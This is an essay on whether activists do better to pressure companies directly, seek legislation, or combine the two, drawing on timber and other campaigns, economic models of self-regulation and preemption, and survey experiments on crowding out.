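Activists should therefore look for companies likely to yield, which may not be the ones doing the most harm. RAN chose Ford over General Motors as its American carmaker to target over climate change, although General Motors had shown more opposition to action on the climate. Baron and Diermeier give RAN's reasons. Ford sold its cars under one prominent name, while General Motors used many. Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, was thought to sympathise with environmental causes, and the company had gone back on a pledge to raise the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 per cent. Other groups were already attacking it. Most of RAN's reasons concerned how likely Ford was to yield, though Ford also had the worst average fuel economy of the American carmakers.

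Defenders of private politics can answer that winning a concession from the first target helps campaigners reach the others. After Citigroup conceded to RAN over the projects it financed, RAN planned to turn to JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America. Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call both banks and encourage them to follow its example, and RAN accepted. Prince had a commercial reason to offer, since a bank that has taken on a cost wants its competitors to bear it too. RAN also asks each successive company in an industry for more than the last, which reduces the disadvantage of conceding first.

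By the same logic, a company that convinces activists it will never bargain becomes a less attractive target. Baron and Diermeier suggest that firms in frequently targeted industries, such as tobacco and alcohol, may benefit from a reputation for toughness. Private politics is therefore likely to work best on companies that already care somewhat about the issue or their image. Activists mostly cannot put pressure on producers without a brand unless those producers sell to companies that have one.

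### Confrontational and cooperative groups

The presence of a radical activist group can let a moderate one obtain more than it could alone, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The term also refers to radicals making moderates look more reasonable by comparison. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, give the example of Staples, an office-supplies chain that resumed buying from Asia Pulp & Paper after the supplier, which had been accused of deforestation in Indonesia, pledged to preserve forests. Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring the pledge, while the Rainforest Action Network went on protesting at its stores, which made Greenpeace a more valuable partner.

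Baron, Neale and Rao studied this bargaining in an online experiment about internet privacy. Each participant played one of two firms, a cooperative group or a confrontational group. Both firms tracked internet users for advertisers, but one had a basic privacy policy and the other had none. They competed to work with the cooperative group by offering to give up profit for stronger privacy. The group's endorsement was worth $20 to the firm it chose. The confrontational group would then attack the other firm, costing it $30, $45 or $52 depending on the attacking group's budget. In theory, if neither firm expected favouritism, each should offer the value of the endorsement plus the harm it would avoid, a total of $50, $65 or $72.

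The experiment produced 837 usable responses across all roles. The firms' average offers rose with the threat but were $8 to $14 below the amounts the theory predicted. About two-thirds of participants playing the cooperative group chose to pay to strengthen the other group's campaign. Both kinds of activist favoured the firm that already had a privacy policy. Of the cooperative players, 69 per cent chose it as their partner, and confrontational players who could set separate budgets spent about $12 attacking it and about $21 attacking its competitor.

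These results support the bargaining sense of the radical flank effect more than the other sense, because participants' choices depended little on how extreme they thought the confrontational group was. The rise in offers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers gave the firm players a table of payoffs for each level of harm and dropped anyone who lowered an offer when the threat grew, assuming they had misunderstood the game. The researchers say they designed the experiment to measure behaviour within their theory, not to test the theory. Participants earned between $1.00 and $1.50, so although the experiment shows that people can see the logic of the arrangement, it doesn't show how a company's board would respond to it.

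Donors may create the same division of labour without any agreement between the groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, which distributes money to non-profit groups, gave $97,000 to RAN and more than $100,000 each to Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund. The Environmental Defense Fund has an office in Walmart's home town to work with the company.

### How much campaigns hurt

All this depends on companies believing the threat. RAN avoids the word "boycott" because it has concluded that it cannot easily show a company that a campaign has reduced its sales. It attacks the company's reputation instead, and share prices offer one way to see whether such attacks have an effect. Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, examined how share prices moved after protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Protests had more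 effect when they concerned workers or consumers and when they drew more press coverage. They had less effect when the press had already written a great deal about the company, perhaps because investors then had other information. A campaign over a distant forest does not easily meet the first condition unless it can give the company's own customers a grievance.

A fall in a firm's share price does not mean that the firm has changed its policy. Baron and Diermeier cite a 1999 study by Monroe Friedman of campaigns against animal testing by the animal-rights group PETA, which succeeded against cosmetics companies and failed against pharmaceutical ones. This fits the model, since shoppers can switch brands of lipstick more easily than patients can switch medicines, though drug companies also had more to lose by giving up the tests. Baron and Diermeier also cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000),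 who found that firms cut toxic emissions further below the legal limits in states with more environmentalists. Those firms may have feared protests, but such states are also more likely to pass stricter laws, so the finding cannot show which threat the firms were responding to.

### Promises on paper

Critics of private politics object that a company can end a campaign with a promise and then change very little. The model helps to explain why. A retailer that expects to lose 12 million by refusing will not make changes that cost 20 million, but it will sign a vague pledge that costs 2 million if the campaigners accept it and end the campaign. Companies can also counter a campaign by publicizing their other good works, a tactic studied by McDonnell and King (2013), whom Baron, Neale and Rao cite.

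Defenders of this approach reply that campaigners can make demands that outsiders can check. Home Depot's 1999 pledge named no forests, whereas its 2024 policy lists regions and the certificates required for each. *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) argues that certification offers the strongest regulation of the private alternatives, citing its tracking of responsibly produced goods along the supply chain. The computer maker Dell took a simpler approach. According to Vandenbergh and Gilligan, it asked suppliers to report their emissions and to set public goals for reducing them, and warned that failure could "diminish your ability to compete for Dell's business". The response rate was 94 per cent, but a supplier can report its emissions accurately even as they rise.

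Checking that a company has kept its promise costs money. Baron and Diermeier note that a seal of approval may need continual auditing, which is one reason activists rely more on threats than on rewards. A demand that a company cannot evade also costs the company more to meet, so the threat behind it has to be larger. Campaigners with a limited budget may have to choose between a broad promise that nobody can verify and a narrow one that an auditor can check.

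Cashore suggests asking companies only to exclude illegally harvested wood or fish, a demand many would welcome. Firms that already obey the law would have little to change and would benefit from seeing competitors punished for breaking it. Tracing goods to enforce this rule would also create the records auditors need to apply a stricter one.

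## The case for seeking law first

A buyer's promise to refuse illegally harvested wood protects forests only as far as the law does in the country where the trees grow. People who favor seeking law first therefore want campaigners to work on that law directly. A statute covers every firm in its territory, including those without a brand to protect, and carries penalties for violations. It also survives a change of management, unlike Home Depot's early work on certified wood, which lapsed after one vice-president left. Advocates of this approach argue, finally, that campaigners cannot spend the same money and time on both a company and a legislature.

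### Shoppers and citizens

Robert Reich, who was Bill Clinton's labor secretary and later taught public policy at Berkeley, holds the most sweeping version of this view. In *The Paradox of Supercapitalism*, the introduction to his book on the subject, Reich (2008) notes that most people reward low prices and high returns as shoppers and investors but, as citizens, dislike the low wages and environmental damage that often result. He argues that competition has grown so intense since the 1970s that a company that takes on a cost for the public good loses customers or capital to one that does not.

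Reich would change "the current rules of the game" rather than blame Wal-Mart's managers for following them. A shopper who pays more out of conscience cannot be sure that anyone else will, so the sacrifice may achieve nothing. Reich says he would give up some of his bargains if he knew that everyone else was doing the same, and a law can give him that assurance.

In *Supercapitalism and its Discontents* (Johnson 2008), an interview with Alan Johnson, Reich defended his description of campaigns against single companies as "an ersatz politics". He said that few people would join a boycott of Wal-Mart, and that if they did hurt it, a similar company would take its place. He made an exception for campaigns for union recognition. He also thought corporate responsibility dangerous because it persuades the public that somebody is dealing with a problem. Politicians benefit too, since they can look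 like champions by scolding a company, whereas proposing a bill would risk its donations.

The timber campaigns only partly support his argument. Lowe's and other large chains matched Home Depot's pledge, although they could have undercut it. But the pledge required only "minor changes" to Home Depot's supply chain, so it is a poor test of what competitors do when restraint is expensive.

Reich also told Johnson that if environmental care were profitable, companies would be doing it already. The economist Thomas Lyon, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2003), gives a counter-example. The Natural Resources Defense Council helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at its plant in Midland, Michigan, by 37 per cent, saving the company $5.6 million a year. The case undermines Reich's reasoning, because Dow had evidently been missing a profitable improvement. However, none of the 65 other firms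 the group then approached would take part, which supports his conclusion that voluntary action will not spread far.

*The Monster of Supercapitalism* (2010), a reply in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, rejects Robert Reich's claim that advocates of business ethics would do better to work on legislation. It argues that law and democracy themselves need morality. That may be true, but a campaign group cannot use it to decide how to divide its budget.

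David Vogel, a political scientist also at Berkeley, took a more moderate position in *The Market for Virtue* (2005). He accepted that activist pressure had improved the conduct of some companies, but he argued that responsible behaviour is profitable only for some firms in some circumstances, because too few customers and investors reward it. Vogel concluded that private rules could not replace government regulation, and that a company's influence on public policy might matter more than its voluntary programmes.

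### Where the goods are made

Reich's argument is about shoppers and investors in rich countries. Tim Bartley, the sociologist who traced the origins of certification, later studied the forests and factories that supply those countries. In *Rules without Rights*, he compares forest and labour standards in Indonesia and China. He uses the phrase "hope of transcendence" for the belief that a demanding buyer can bring suppliers anywhere up to the best global practice. Jason Clay of WWF expressed this hope in a 2010 talk, when he said that between 300 and 500 companies control at least 70 per cent of the trade in the most important commodities, and that if they change, "the rest will happen automatically".

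Bartley's first example is the Javanese state forestry corporation that received the pioneering certificate of 1990. By 2001 its armed guards and local villagers were clashing so violently that the Rainforest Alliance suspended its certificates. Several forests regained them after the corporation disarmed the guards and started a production-sharing scheme. Villagers still had little control over the land, and the auditors could not grant them land rights.

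Yue Yuen, the world's largest maker of athletic shoes, supplies Nike, Adidas and Reebok. After auditors began visiting its complex in south China, managers at first falsified records, then replaced toxic glues and opened counselling rooms for workers with grievances. The company won praise for going beyond what the law required. After discovering that the company had not been paying its legally required contributions to their social insurance, more than 40,000 workers went on strike for ten days in 2014.

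Bartley also compared certified factories with others, which matters because these examples could be unrepresentative. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* reports that in China he found no difference in wages, late payment, verbal abuse or workers' knowledge of labour law, after allowing for the workers' backgrounds and the size and ownership of the factory. In Indonesia, major grievances were as common in certified factories as in uncertified ones.

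Forest standards did better. Bartley (2018), in *Was Karl Polanyi wrong?*, reports that the Forest Stewardship Council's rules on logging, ecosystems and community land claims stayed fairly stringent. It was less strict on workers' rights, and auditors rarely even noted that China restricted timber workers' right to organise. He attributes this gap partly to stronger watchdogs for land than for labour, and partly to forestry being visible and harder to move than a clothing factory. Environmental campaigners therefore have more reason to trust private rules than labour campaigners do. Even so, Bartley concludes that private rules for both land and labour "have mostly failed to produce meaningful forms of sustainability and fairness", because the state still shapes what a supplier can and will do.

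### What a company campaign costs

In *Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Aaron Chatterji and Siona Listokin make the argument from limited resources most directly. Their example is Wal-Mart Watch, which the president of a large American service workers' union set up in 2005 with a budget of $5 million a year. Nearly two years later, the group and a parallel one had kept Wal-Mart out of a number of communities and won a few court cases, but wages were unchanged, benefits were still restrictive and the workers had no union. Chatterji and Listokin ask what the same activists could have done for a higher national minimum wage or national health care. Such a law would also have applied to Wal-Mart's competitors, removing one of its main reasons to resist.

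A campaign can win a code of conduct and gain little from it. Suppose one code for clothing factories requires a living wage and recognition of unions, while a rival code requires only respect for workers. The second is cheaper to follow, so if shoppers cannot tell the two apart, companies will choose it, and those that keep to the strict code will lose orders. This race to the bottom does not always happen. Bartley found that in forestry, competition from the Forest Stewardship Council pushed the industry's own schemes to become stricter.

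The argument about resources is weakened by comparing a real company campaign with an imagined political one. Chatterji and Listokin themselves mention a 1995 bill against child labour that Congress never voted on, and a Maryland law on health benefits, aimed at Wal-Mart, that a federal court overturned. Two years is also a short trial, given that the Rainforest Action Network allows three to five for a campaign. Resources do not always transfer from company campaigns to political ones, either. A volunteer who will picket a shop may have no interest in lobbying a senator, and American law limits the share of their budgets that charities can spend on lobbying.

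### How firms can make a law not worth fighting for

Companies sometimes restrain themselves before anyone campaigns against them, because they fear a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a sequence of choices. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether organising for a law is worth the effort, and if they organise, the two sides compete to influence how strict the law will be.

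Suppose a law is worth 100 to citizens and winning it would cost them 60. If firms do nothing, citizens fight for the law and end up with 40. If firms first take a voluntary step worth 45, the law would add only 55, less than the 60 it would cost to win, so citizens don't fight for it. They end up with 45, which is 5 more than if they had fought and won.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If B is the value of the law, C the cost of winning it and s the value of the voluntary step, citizens fight only when

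B − s > C

To prevent a fight, firms must therefore offer citizens at least B − C, which is what citizens would have had left after winning. In the example, the smallest step that works is 40. Firms also gain if that step costs them less than the law and the lobbying against it would have. The result still holds when the outcome is uncertain. With an 80 per cent chance of success, citizens who had nothing would gain 20 on average by fighting, and firms would have to offer at least 25 to prevent it.

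Maxwell and his colleagues show that, under certain conditions, self-regulation, if it happens, leaves some people better off and nobody worse off after counting the costs of influencing policy. They do not prove that preemption is always harmless. In *Regulation*, Lyon adds that citizens who find the industry's efforts insufficient can still use the political resources they saved to press for more.

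The model supports seeking law first in one respect, because how much firms do voluntarily depends on how easily citizens could win a law. If the cost of winning fell from 60 to 30, firms would have to offer at least 70 to keep citizens from seeking one. If it rose above 100, firms would not need to offer anything. A group that gets better at passing laws can therefore win more from companies even when no law passes. Consistent with this, Maxwell and colleagues found a link between membership of conservation groups and cuts in toxic emissions.

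But citizens must judge the voluntary step correctly. If they think it is worth 45 when it is worth only 20, they will stop and end up 20 worse off than if they had fought. This is a real danger, since in the experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules. Firms must also keep their word, or citizens must be able to fight again as easily as before. The chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme when the deaths at Bhopal had made new laws likely, and such an opportunity to legislate may not return.

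The calculation also treats citizens as a single group. If campaigners in London would have paid the 60 and villagers in Borneo would have received the 100, the voluntary step leaves the villagers with only 45, while the campaigners keep the money saved. Preemption can therefore harm the people the law was meant to protect even when the total rises.

Finally, the voluntary step costs citizens nothing in this example, because firms take it out of fear of a law. If citizens had to win it through a boycott that cost them 10, they would end with 35, less than the 40 they would get by fighting for the law. The model therefore cannot show that a company campaign is worth its cost, and Chatterji and Listokin's question about the budget remains open.

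A one-off calculation also leaves out the harm done by waiting. In the later model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which follows firms, activists and a regulator over time, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. If companies are still clearing a forest, the harm from the delay may outweigh the saving.

### Unenforced laws, captured regulators and blocked legislatures

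State enforcement fails in the same factories as private auditing, so passing a law does not ensure that firms obey it. In Bartley's Indonesian sample, 30 per cent of workers had non-permanent jobs in certified and uncertified factories alike, although Indonesian law expressly prohibits this, according to LSE Review of Books. Yue Yuen broke Chinese law for years under a government with ample power to enforce it. Supporters of law can reply that Yue Yuen's workers were claiming money they were already legally owed, whereas a brand can rewrite its code whenever it likes. Enforcement can also improve, as it did in Brazil's forests after 2004.

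A regulator may also favour the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. Daubanes and Rochet (2013), in *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, model a captured regulator as one that gives extra weight to the firm's profits. Suppose dismantling an old oil platform safely would cost 10, and the regulator counts the firm's costs at one and a half times their true value. The regulator will order the work only if the benefits are at least 15, so it will not order work worth between 10 and 15. But if it expects a boycott to force the company to do the work anyway, it can avoid the cost of the boycott by ordering the work at the start. Activists can therefore make a captured regulator behave as if it were less biased.

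Campaigners can also push a company into a mistake. Shell estimated that the Brent Spar contained 50 tonnes of oil, and the British government approved its plan to sink the platform. Greenpeace put the figure at 5,500 tonnes, and its boycott succeeded. Later audits found between 75 and 100 tonnes. Daubanes and Rochet's result holds only if a regulator can order the work, so it supports pressing companies as well as governments, but not giving up on law.

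The objection that some legislatures will not act is harder to answer. Chatterji and Listokin acknowledge that activists turned to companies after a series of "crushing defeats" in national politics. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, activists benefit from private politics when no regulator is active, and Vandenbergh and Gilligan described that situation in Washington. Law can be reversed too. In 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency rescinded its finding on greenhouse gases. But statutes are more durable than agency decisions, and the deadlock that prevented new environmental statutes after 1990 also protected the old ones.

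Reich's answer is to repair the legislature. He proposed to Johnson that candidates receive donations through a trust that hides who gave them, so that companies would have no reason to buy influence. Some companies might welcome this, since they lobby largely to keep up with their competitors, and several chief executives had backed an earlier law limiting campaign money. But the politicians who would have to pass the reform depend on the donations it would make anonymous. More than a decade later, in Common Dreams (2019), Reich still argued that laws to make corporations responsible would have to wait until big money was out of politics.

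## The case for using the two routes together

Campaigners who follow Reich's advice and wait for law until big money is out of politics may wait for decades. Others argue that pressure on companies can make law more likely or more effective, and that law can do the same for private action. Economists call this relation complementarity. Lambin and Thorlakson (2018), in *Sustainability Standards*, a review of labels and codes in tropical farming and forestry, conclude that public and private rules "work best in tandem". But they also describe governments and labels hindering each other, so the case for using both routes depends on the conditions.

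### Companies that want a law

A company that has given in to campaigners has a reason to want its competitors bound by the same rules, as British Columbia's logging companies did when they welcomed the Great Bear Act. Such a law costs the company little because it has already changed its practices, but the company has no reason to support a law stricter than the standard it already meets.

Companies may support a law for the same reason even when no campaign has targeted them. *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2012) attributes the 2008 American ban on illegally logged timber to an alliance between environmental groups and domestic forest firms worried about illegal imports. These firms wanted competitors to face rules like those they already obeyed at home. The case shows that companies will help pass a law that burdens their competitors, but it does not show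 that campaigners must first win a concession to create such allies.

Officials may also learn from a company's voluntary change that a law would be affordable. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes two firms and a government that does not know whether a cleaner technology is cheap or expensive. The firms know, and one can use the technology at lower cost, so it would profit from a law that forced both to adopt it. The government would pass the law if it knew the technology was cheap, but it thinks this unlikely. The efficient firm can persuade the government by adopting the technology early and bearing the cost alone for a while. An announcement would not be enough, because the firm would profit from the law in either case and so would call the technology cheap even if it were not.

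Early adoption is convincing evidence that a technology is cheap only if the firm would not also adopt early when it was expensive. Suppose that if the technology is cheap, adopting early costs the firm 4 and the law raises its profits by 10. If it is expensive, adopting early costs 9 and the law raises profits by 6. The firm then adopts early only if the technology is cheap, so the government can safely regulate when it does. If adopting early cost only 5 in the expensive case, the firm would be tempted to do it anyway to make the technology look cheap. Denicolò shows that firms may then sometimes adopt early even though a tougher law would do more harm than good.

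A boycott can make it harder for officials to judge a technology's cost from a firm's decision to adopt it. If refusing to change would cost the firm 10 in lost business, it would adopt the technology early whether it was cheap or expensive, and officials would learn nothing from its decision. They would have to look at what the change actually cost. Home Depot's pledge, for example, was too vague to show what a strict rule would cost.

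Denicolò names DuPont and the oil company Arco as firms that went beyond existing rules and called for stricter ones. Companies also exceeded the rules before Congress passed an appliance-efficiency law in 1987 and tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. But they may have tried and failed to prevent those laws, as firms try to do in the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, or they may have seen the laws coming.

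### What auditors and officials can do for each other

A regulator needs to know what firms are doing, and private auditors may already be collecting that information. The Forest Stewardship Council requires yearly checks on certified forests and public summaries of what the auditors find. A product can carry the label only if every company that handles the wood between the forest and the shop also holds a certificate. A government can use these records and the people who compile them, as the European Union did when it let timber importers rely on recognised private monitoring. Overdevest and Zeitlin expect the auditors to improve once officials are checking their work.

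According to Lambin and Thorlakson, voluntary certification in Indonesia led to better-trained auditors and better methods, which improved the official checks on whether timber was legal. Bolivia went further and copied several of the FSC's criteria into its forest code. It also gave tax breaks for certified wood and exempted certified companies from government audits. The exemption saved companies money, but it left the state dependent on the private auditors.

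Governments help private schemes too. Lambin and Thorlakson cite a synthesis of case studies from developing countries in which 70 per cent of producers certified by the Forest Stewardship Council or the Marine Stewardship Council had some government support. The figure does not show how much that support mattered, because it leaves out producers who received help and still failed to qualify.

Officials can also raise or lower private standards by deciding which labels to accept. In 2005 the British government found that two industry-backed forest labels, the international PEFC and the American SFI, did not meet its requirements for public purchasing. This gave both a reason to become stricter. Environmental groups had been publishing similar comparisons, hoping buyers would reject the industry labels. Overdevest and Zeitlin report that the labels instead moved closer to the FSC, for example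 by adding independent audits and consultation with outsiders. But most of the comparisons were of written standards, so they cannot show whether loggers behaved differently.

The European Commission was less selective about biofuels. It recognised 17 certification schemes, many of which met little more than the minimum needed to enter the market. Producers had no reason to choose a stricter scheme when a weaker one gave them the same access. Official recognition therefore strengthens private rules only if officials reject weak schemes.

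Sometimes a company cannot satisfy both a private standard and government policy. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which certifies plantations, requires growers to protect forests of high conservation value, while Indonesian policy required companies to use all the land in their concessions. In 2011 Indonesia launched a mandatory palm oil standard that did not ban clearing primary forest. Pressure on buyers could not remove the conflict over land use, since only the Indonesian government could change its policy.

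### A game between a firm, activists and a regulator

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, analyses both routes in a single model. A firm profits from a harmful practice and can give it up voluntarily, activists can boycott the firm, and a regulator can impose a rule. The three players interact repeatedly until the firm or the regulator ends the practice.

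Until the firm changes or the regulator steps in, a boycott takes business from the firm and uses up the activists' money and effort, while the regulator has to tolerate the harm. But the firm gives up profit when it changes, and the regulator must pay to write and enforce a rule. Each player therefore has a reason to hold out in the hope that another will act first.

Egorov and Harstad find that an active regulator reverses who benefits from private politics. Firms regulate themselves to avoid or end a boycott when there is no active regulator, which helps activists and hurts firms. With an active regulator, they do so to forestall a law, which helps firms and hurts activists. The 2015 version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* specifies that these gains and losses are relative to a world in which firms cannot regulate themselves.

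A simpler game with invented numbers shows why the result reverses. A factory dumps waste that causes 2 of harm a month, and stopping would cost it 1 a month. Suppose first that no regulator will act. If the factory cannot stop voluntarily, a boycott is pointless and the dumping continues. If it can stop, activists can threaten a boycott that would cost it 3 a month, and a factory that expects them to persist will give in, perhaps before the boycott begins. The factory's ability to regulate itself therefore makes the activists better off and the factory worse off.

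The factory may still hold out if it thinks the activists will tire and quit. One more month of boycott costs it 2 more than giving in. If the activists quitting would save it 60 over the next five years, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that they quit that month is more than one in thirty.

This version of the example adds a regulator and, for simplicity, leaves out the boycott. Imposing a rule would cost the regulator 8 and the factory a one-off 5 in paperwork and lost flexibility, on top of the factory's 1 a month for stopping. If the factory could not stop voluntarily, the regulator would impose the rule at once, because the harm would soon exceed 8.

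If the factory can stop voluntarily, the regulator has a reason to wait, since the factory may save the regulator the 8. But the factory also gains by waiting. It would keep dumping if it knew the regulator would never act, and the regulator would not act if it knew the factory was about to stop. The regulator moves first each month, and each side acts with some probability because neither can be certain what the other will do.

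The factory is indifferent between stopping and waiting when the cost it saves in a month equals the chance of a rule next month times the burden of that rule. The regulator is indifferent when imposing the rule now costs as much as waiting, which carries the risk of another month's harm and then the cost of the rule. These two conditions give

r = c / L  and  s = d / (d + K)

where r is the monthly chance that the regulator acts, s is the chance that the factory stops if the regulator has not acted, c is the factory's monthly cost of stopping, L is the extra burden of a rule, d is the monthly harm and K is the regulator's cost. With the numbers above, both chances are one in five.

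If the factory could not regulate itself, it would face a rule at once. Because it can, the dumping lasts about 1.8 months on average, and the activists suffer about 3.6 of extra harm. The factory's expected loss falls from 5 to 1, not counting the monthly cost of stopping, which it would bear in either case. The regulator gains nothing, because the harm done during the delay cancels what it saves when it doesn't have to impose a rule.

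The example also shows why the threat of law matters to private bargaining. Without a boycott, the factory would stop only if it feared a rule. A credible deadline would be better still. If the factory knew that the regulator would act next month, it would stop now, since waiting would save it 1 and cost it 5. This would avoid both the delay and the cost of a rule. But when the date arrives, the regulator may prefer to postpone again, so campaigners have reason to ask for a deadline written into law.

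Private audits could help by making a rule cheaper to enforce. If they cut the regulator's cost from 8 to 2, the factory's chance of stopping in any month rises from one in five to one in two, and the dumping lasts about 0.7 months on average. This assumes that the auditors are reliable and that the factory's voluntary change is as good as the rule. If the change is weaker, the activists' losses go beyond the delay.

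In Egorov and Harstad's full model, a boycott makes public regulation more likely when a regulator is active, so their result does not rule out boycotts in those conditions. A regulator that cares about the damage a boycott does could end the boycott by imposing the rule, much as in Daubanes and Rochet's account of captured regulators. Activists are at greater risk from a regulator that waits for a voluntary change it could have required at once.

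### The United States and Europe

In the 2015 version, activism and public regulation are strategic substitutes, meaning that activists have less reason to campaign when they expect officials to act. The model therefore predicts more activism and self-regulation where regulators are less active. Egorov and Harstad say this fits the rise of private politics over time and the contrast between the United States, which relies more on activism and self-regulation, and Europe, which relies more on public regulation. These patterns were already known, so fitting them is weaker evidence for the model than predicting something unknown would be.

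American history fits the model, since campaigners turned increasingly to companies as Congress stopped passing major environmental statutes. The comparison with Europe supports it less well. Friends of the Earth published its *Good Wood Guide* in Britain, and German consumers boycotted Shell over the Brent Spar. Landowners' associations in Finland, Sweden and Germany, all countries with fairly strong environmental rules, created the PEFC label to resist pressure to join the FSC. The United States legislated on illegal timber two years before the European Union did.

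A defender of the model can answer that what matters is whether a regulator is active on the particular issue. No British agency governed logging in Borneo, and the British government had approved Shell's plan. That is reasonable, but it makes comparing continents a poor test of the model, because each continent has active regulators on some issues and none on others. A better test would cover many issues and record officials' readiness to act on each, as it stood before activists chose their targets.

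Egorov (2018) offers a smaller piece of evidence from the airline industry. After a passenger was dragged from a flight, some people announced on Twitter that they would boycott the airline, but he notes that such boycotts rarely catch on. This could be because airlines are closely regulated, or because people lack other carriers on the routes they need to fly.

### Which route should come first

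Advice to use both routes is little help to a group that can afford only one campaign at a time, so Chatterji and Listokin's objection about limited budgets applies here too. Groups can divide the work, as they do when a radical group's threats help a moderate one bargain, but the movement's total budget is still limited.

Supporters of combining the routes can reply that their theory specifies which to use first. Campaigners should start with companies when no regulator is likely to act. If officials are ready to act, campaigners should press for the law and refuse to call off the campaign in return for a voluntary promise. For campaigns that start with companies, Denicolò's model suggests choosing one that can comply more cheaply than its competitors, because it would gain most from a law that bound them all.

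Whether that order is worth following depends on the odds. Suppose a group can run two campaigns, and each attempt to pass a law has a 20 per cent chance of success. Two attempts give it a 36 per cent chance of winning the law. It could instead use the first campaign to target a leading company, with a 60 per cent chance of winning a concession, and the second to pursue the law. If the concession raises the chance of passing the law to 50 per cent, because the company becomes an ally, the group's overall chance of winning the law is 38 per cent, and it may keep the concession even if the law fails. If the concession instead persuades legislators that the problem is solved, and cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 14 per cent.

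Timber campaigners targeted companies first, founding the FSC about fifteen years before the American and European laws against illegal timber. Costa Rica took nearly the opposite order. In the 1990s it replaced fines for illegal clearing with jail sentences, and from 1997 to 2012 it paid landowners to protect 860,000 hectares of forest. It began seeking agreements with the pineapple, palm oil and other farming sectors to stop clearing forest only in 2020. Colombia reached similar agreements with five sectors, including beef and palm oil, but at first they did not reduce deforestation on a large scale, partly because other government policies still rewarded clearing.

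These cases suggest that company promises achieve little where the state is still paying people to do the opposite. They are weaker evidence that law should always come first. Costa Rica's forests had begun to recover largely because beef exports stagnated, and nobody knows what an earlier agreement with its farmers would have done. The timber campaigners had sought a treaty at Rio before most of them committed to certification.

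People who favour pressing firms first, seeking laws first or doing both disagree most directly about how a company's concession affects the chance of a law. In the example, that effect alone accounted for the difference between 38 and 14 per cent. They also disagree about how much company promises and laws change what happens in forests, fisheries and factories, and about leakage, the movement of harm to firms and places that a rule doesn't cover. Even a private rule that works well may lack legitimacy if the people who have to live with it had no say in making it.

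## Whether voluntary action by firms weakens law

A company's promise could weaken or strengthen support for a law on the same subject. Voters may lose interest in the law because they think somebody is already dealing with the problem, or they may decide that the law would cost little because a company has already done what it would require. If the first reaction is stronger, private action reduces the demand for a law or the likelihood of one, which is called crowding out. Researchers can test the effect on demand with survey experiments, in which they tell randomly chosen people about a voluntary step and see whether those people want a law less. They cannot test the effect on likelihood this way, because they cannot observe the same legislature both with and without the promise. Instead, they have to look at what governments did after industries made promises.

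### The experiment that found crowding out

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They surveyed voters, government officials and activists, three groups that can press for strict environmental laws. The survey asked about such laws on six issues, including plastic food and drink packaging and neonicotinoids, which are insecticides that harm bees. They reached the activists through the bird conservation group Audubon.

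Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) reports that people first said how much they supported each law. They then read about ways companies could regulate themselves and answered the same question again. The researchers varied how much the companies did and how many took part. In the packaging case, the commitment was to use containers with either 70 per cent recycled content (deep) or 30 per cent (shallow). It covered either every company in the industry (broad) or half of them (narrow).

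All three groups became less keen on strict rules, most of all when the whole industry took part.

The number of companies that joined the voluntary scheme did more to weaken support for a ban than the amount of recycled plastic they promised to use. This is odd if people were weighing up the environmental benefit. Suppose all the companies are the same size and those outside the scheme use no recycled plastic. If half of them use 70 per cent, the industry's containers average 35 per cent recycled content. If all of them use 30 per cent, the average is slightly lower, at 30 per cent, yet this promise weakens support for a ban more. Perhaps people think of a law mainly as a way to deal with companies that refuse to cooperate, and see less need for one when every company has joined.

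These results suggest that an industry trying to avoid a law would do best to get all its members to sign up to a commitment that demands little of them. A trade association's code of conduct comes much closer to that pattern than campaigns against single companies, which rarely produce it. The chains and builders that made promises after the Home Depot campaign accounted for roughly a fifth of American wood sales, well below the half that the experiment counted as narrow participation.

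### Experiments with real companies

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that a company's announcement can raise support for a law, though the effect depended on people's politics. They ran two studies on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and asked whether people would then back legislation requiring everyone to adopt them. They suggest that legislators could cite companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

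The largest test of the two findings is *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* by Kim, Macey and Underhill. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) Their two experiments drew on companies' actual marketing and included over 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the American population.

The first experiment concerned laws that add a refundable deposit to the price of a bottle. Some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Some were also told that Coca-Cola supported such a law, and others that it opposed one. The company had done both, in different places. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make Coca-Cola more persuasive for or against it. This is evidence against the theory that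 companies do good deeds to gain influence over regulation, at least where the audience is the public.

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm views on them and Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on that issue. Participants read material from Walmart about its efforts, along with support from Friends of the Earth to make those efforts more credible. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. Support for the laws nevertheless rose by about 3 points out of 100.

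Participants who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose the laws, and people who believed this tended to support the laws more. They also thought that the insecticide problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for the laws. Kim and colleagues argue that such opposing reactions usually produce a small net effect. Their analysis shows that the beliefs and support were correlated, but not that one caused the other, because the researchers randomly assigned who read the Walmart material but not what people believed.

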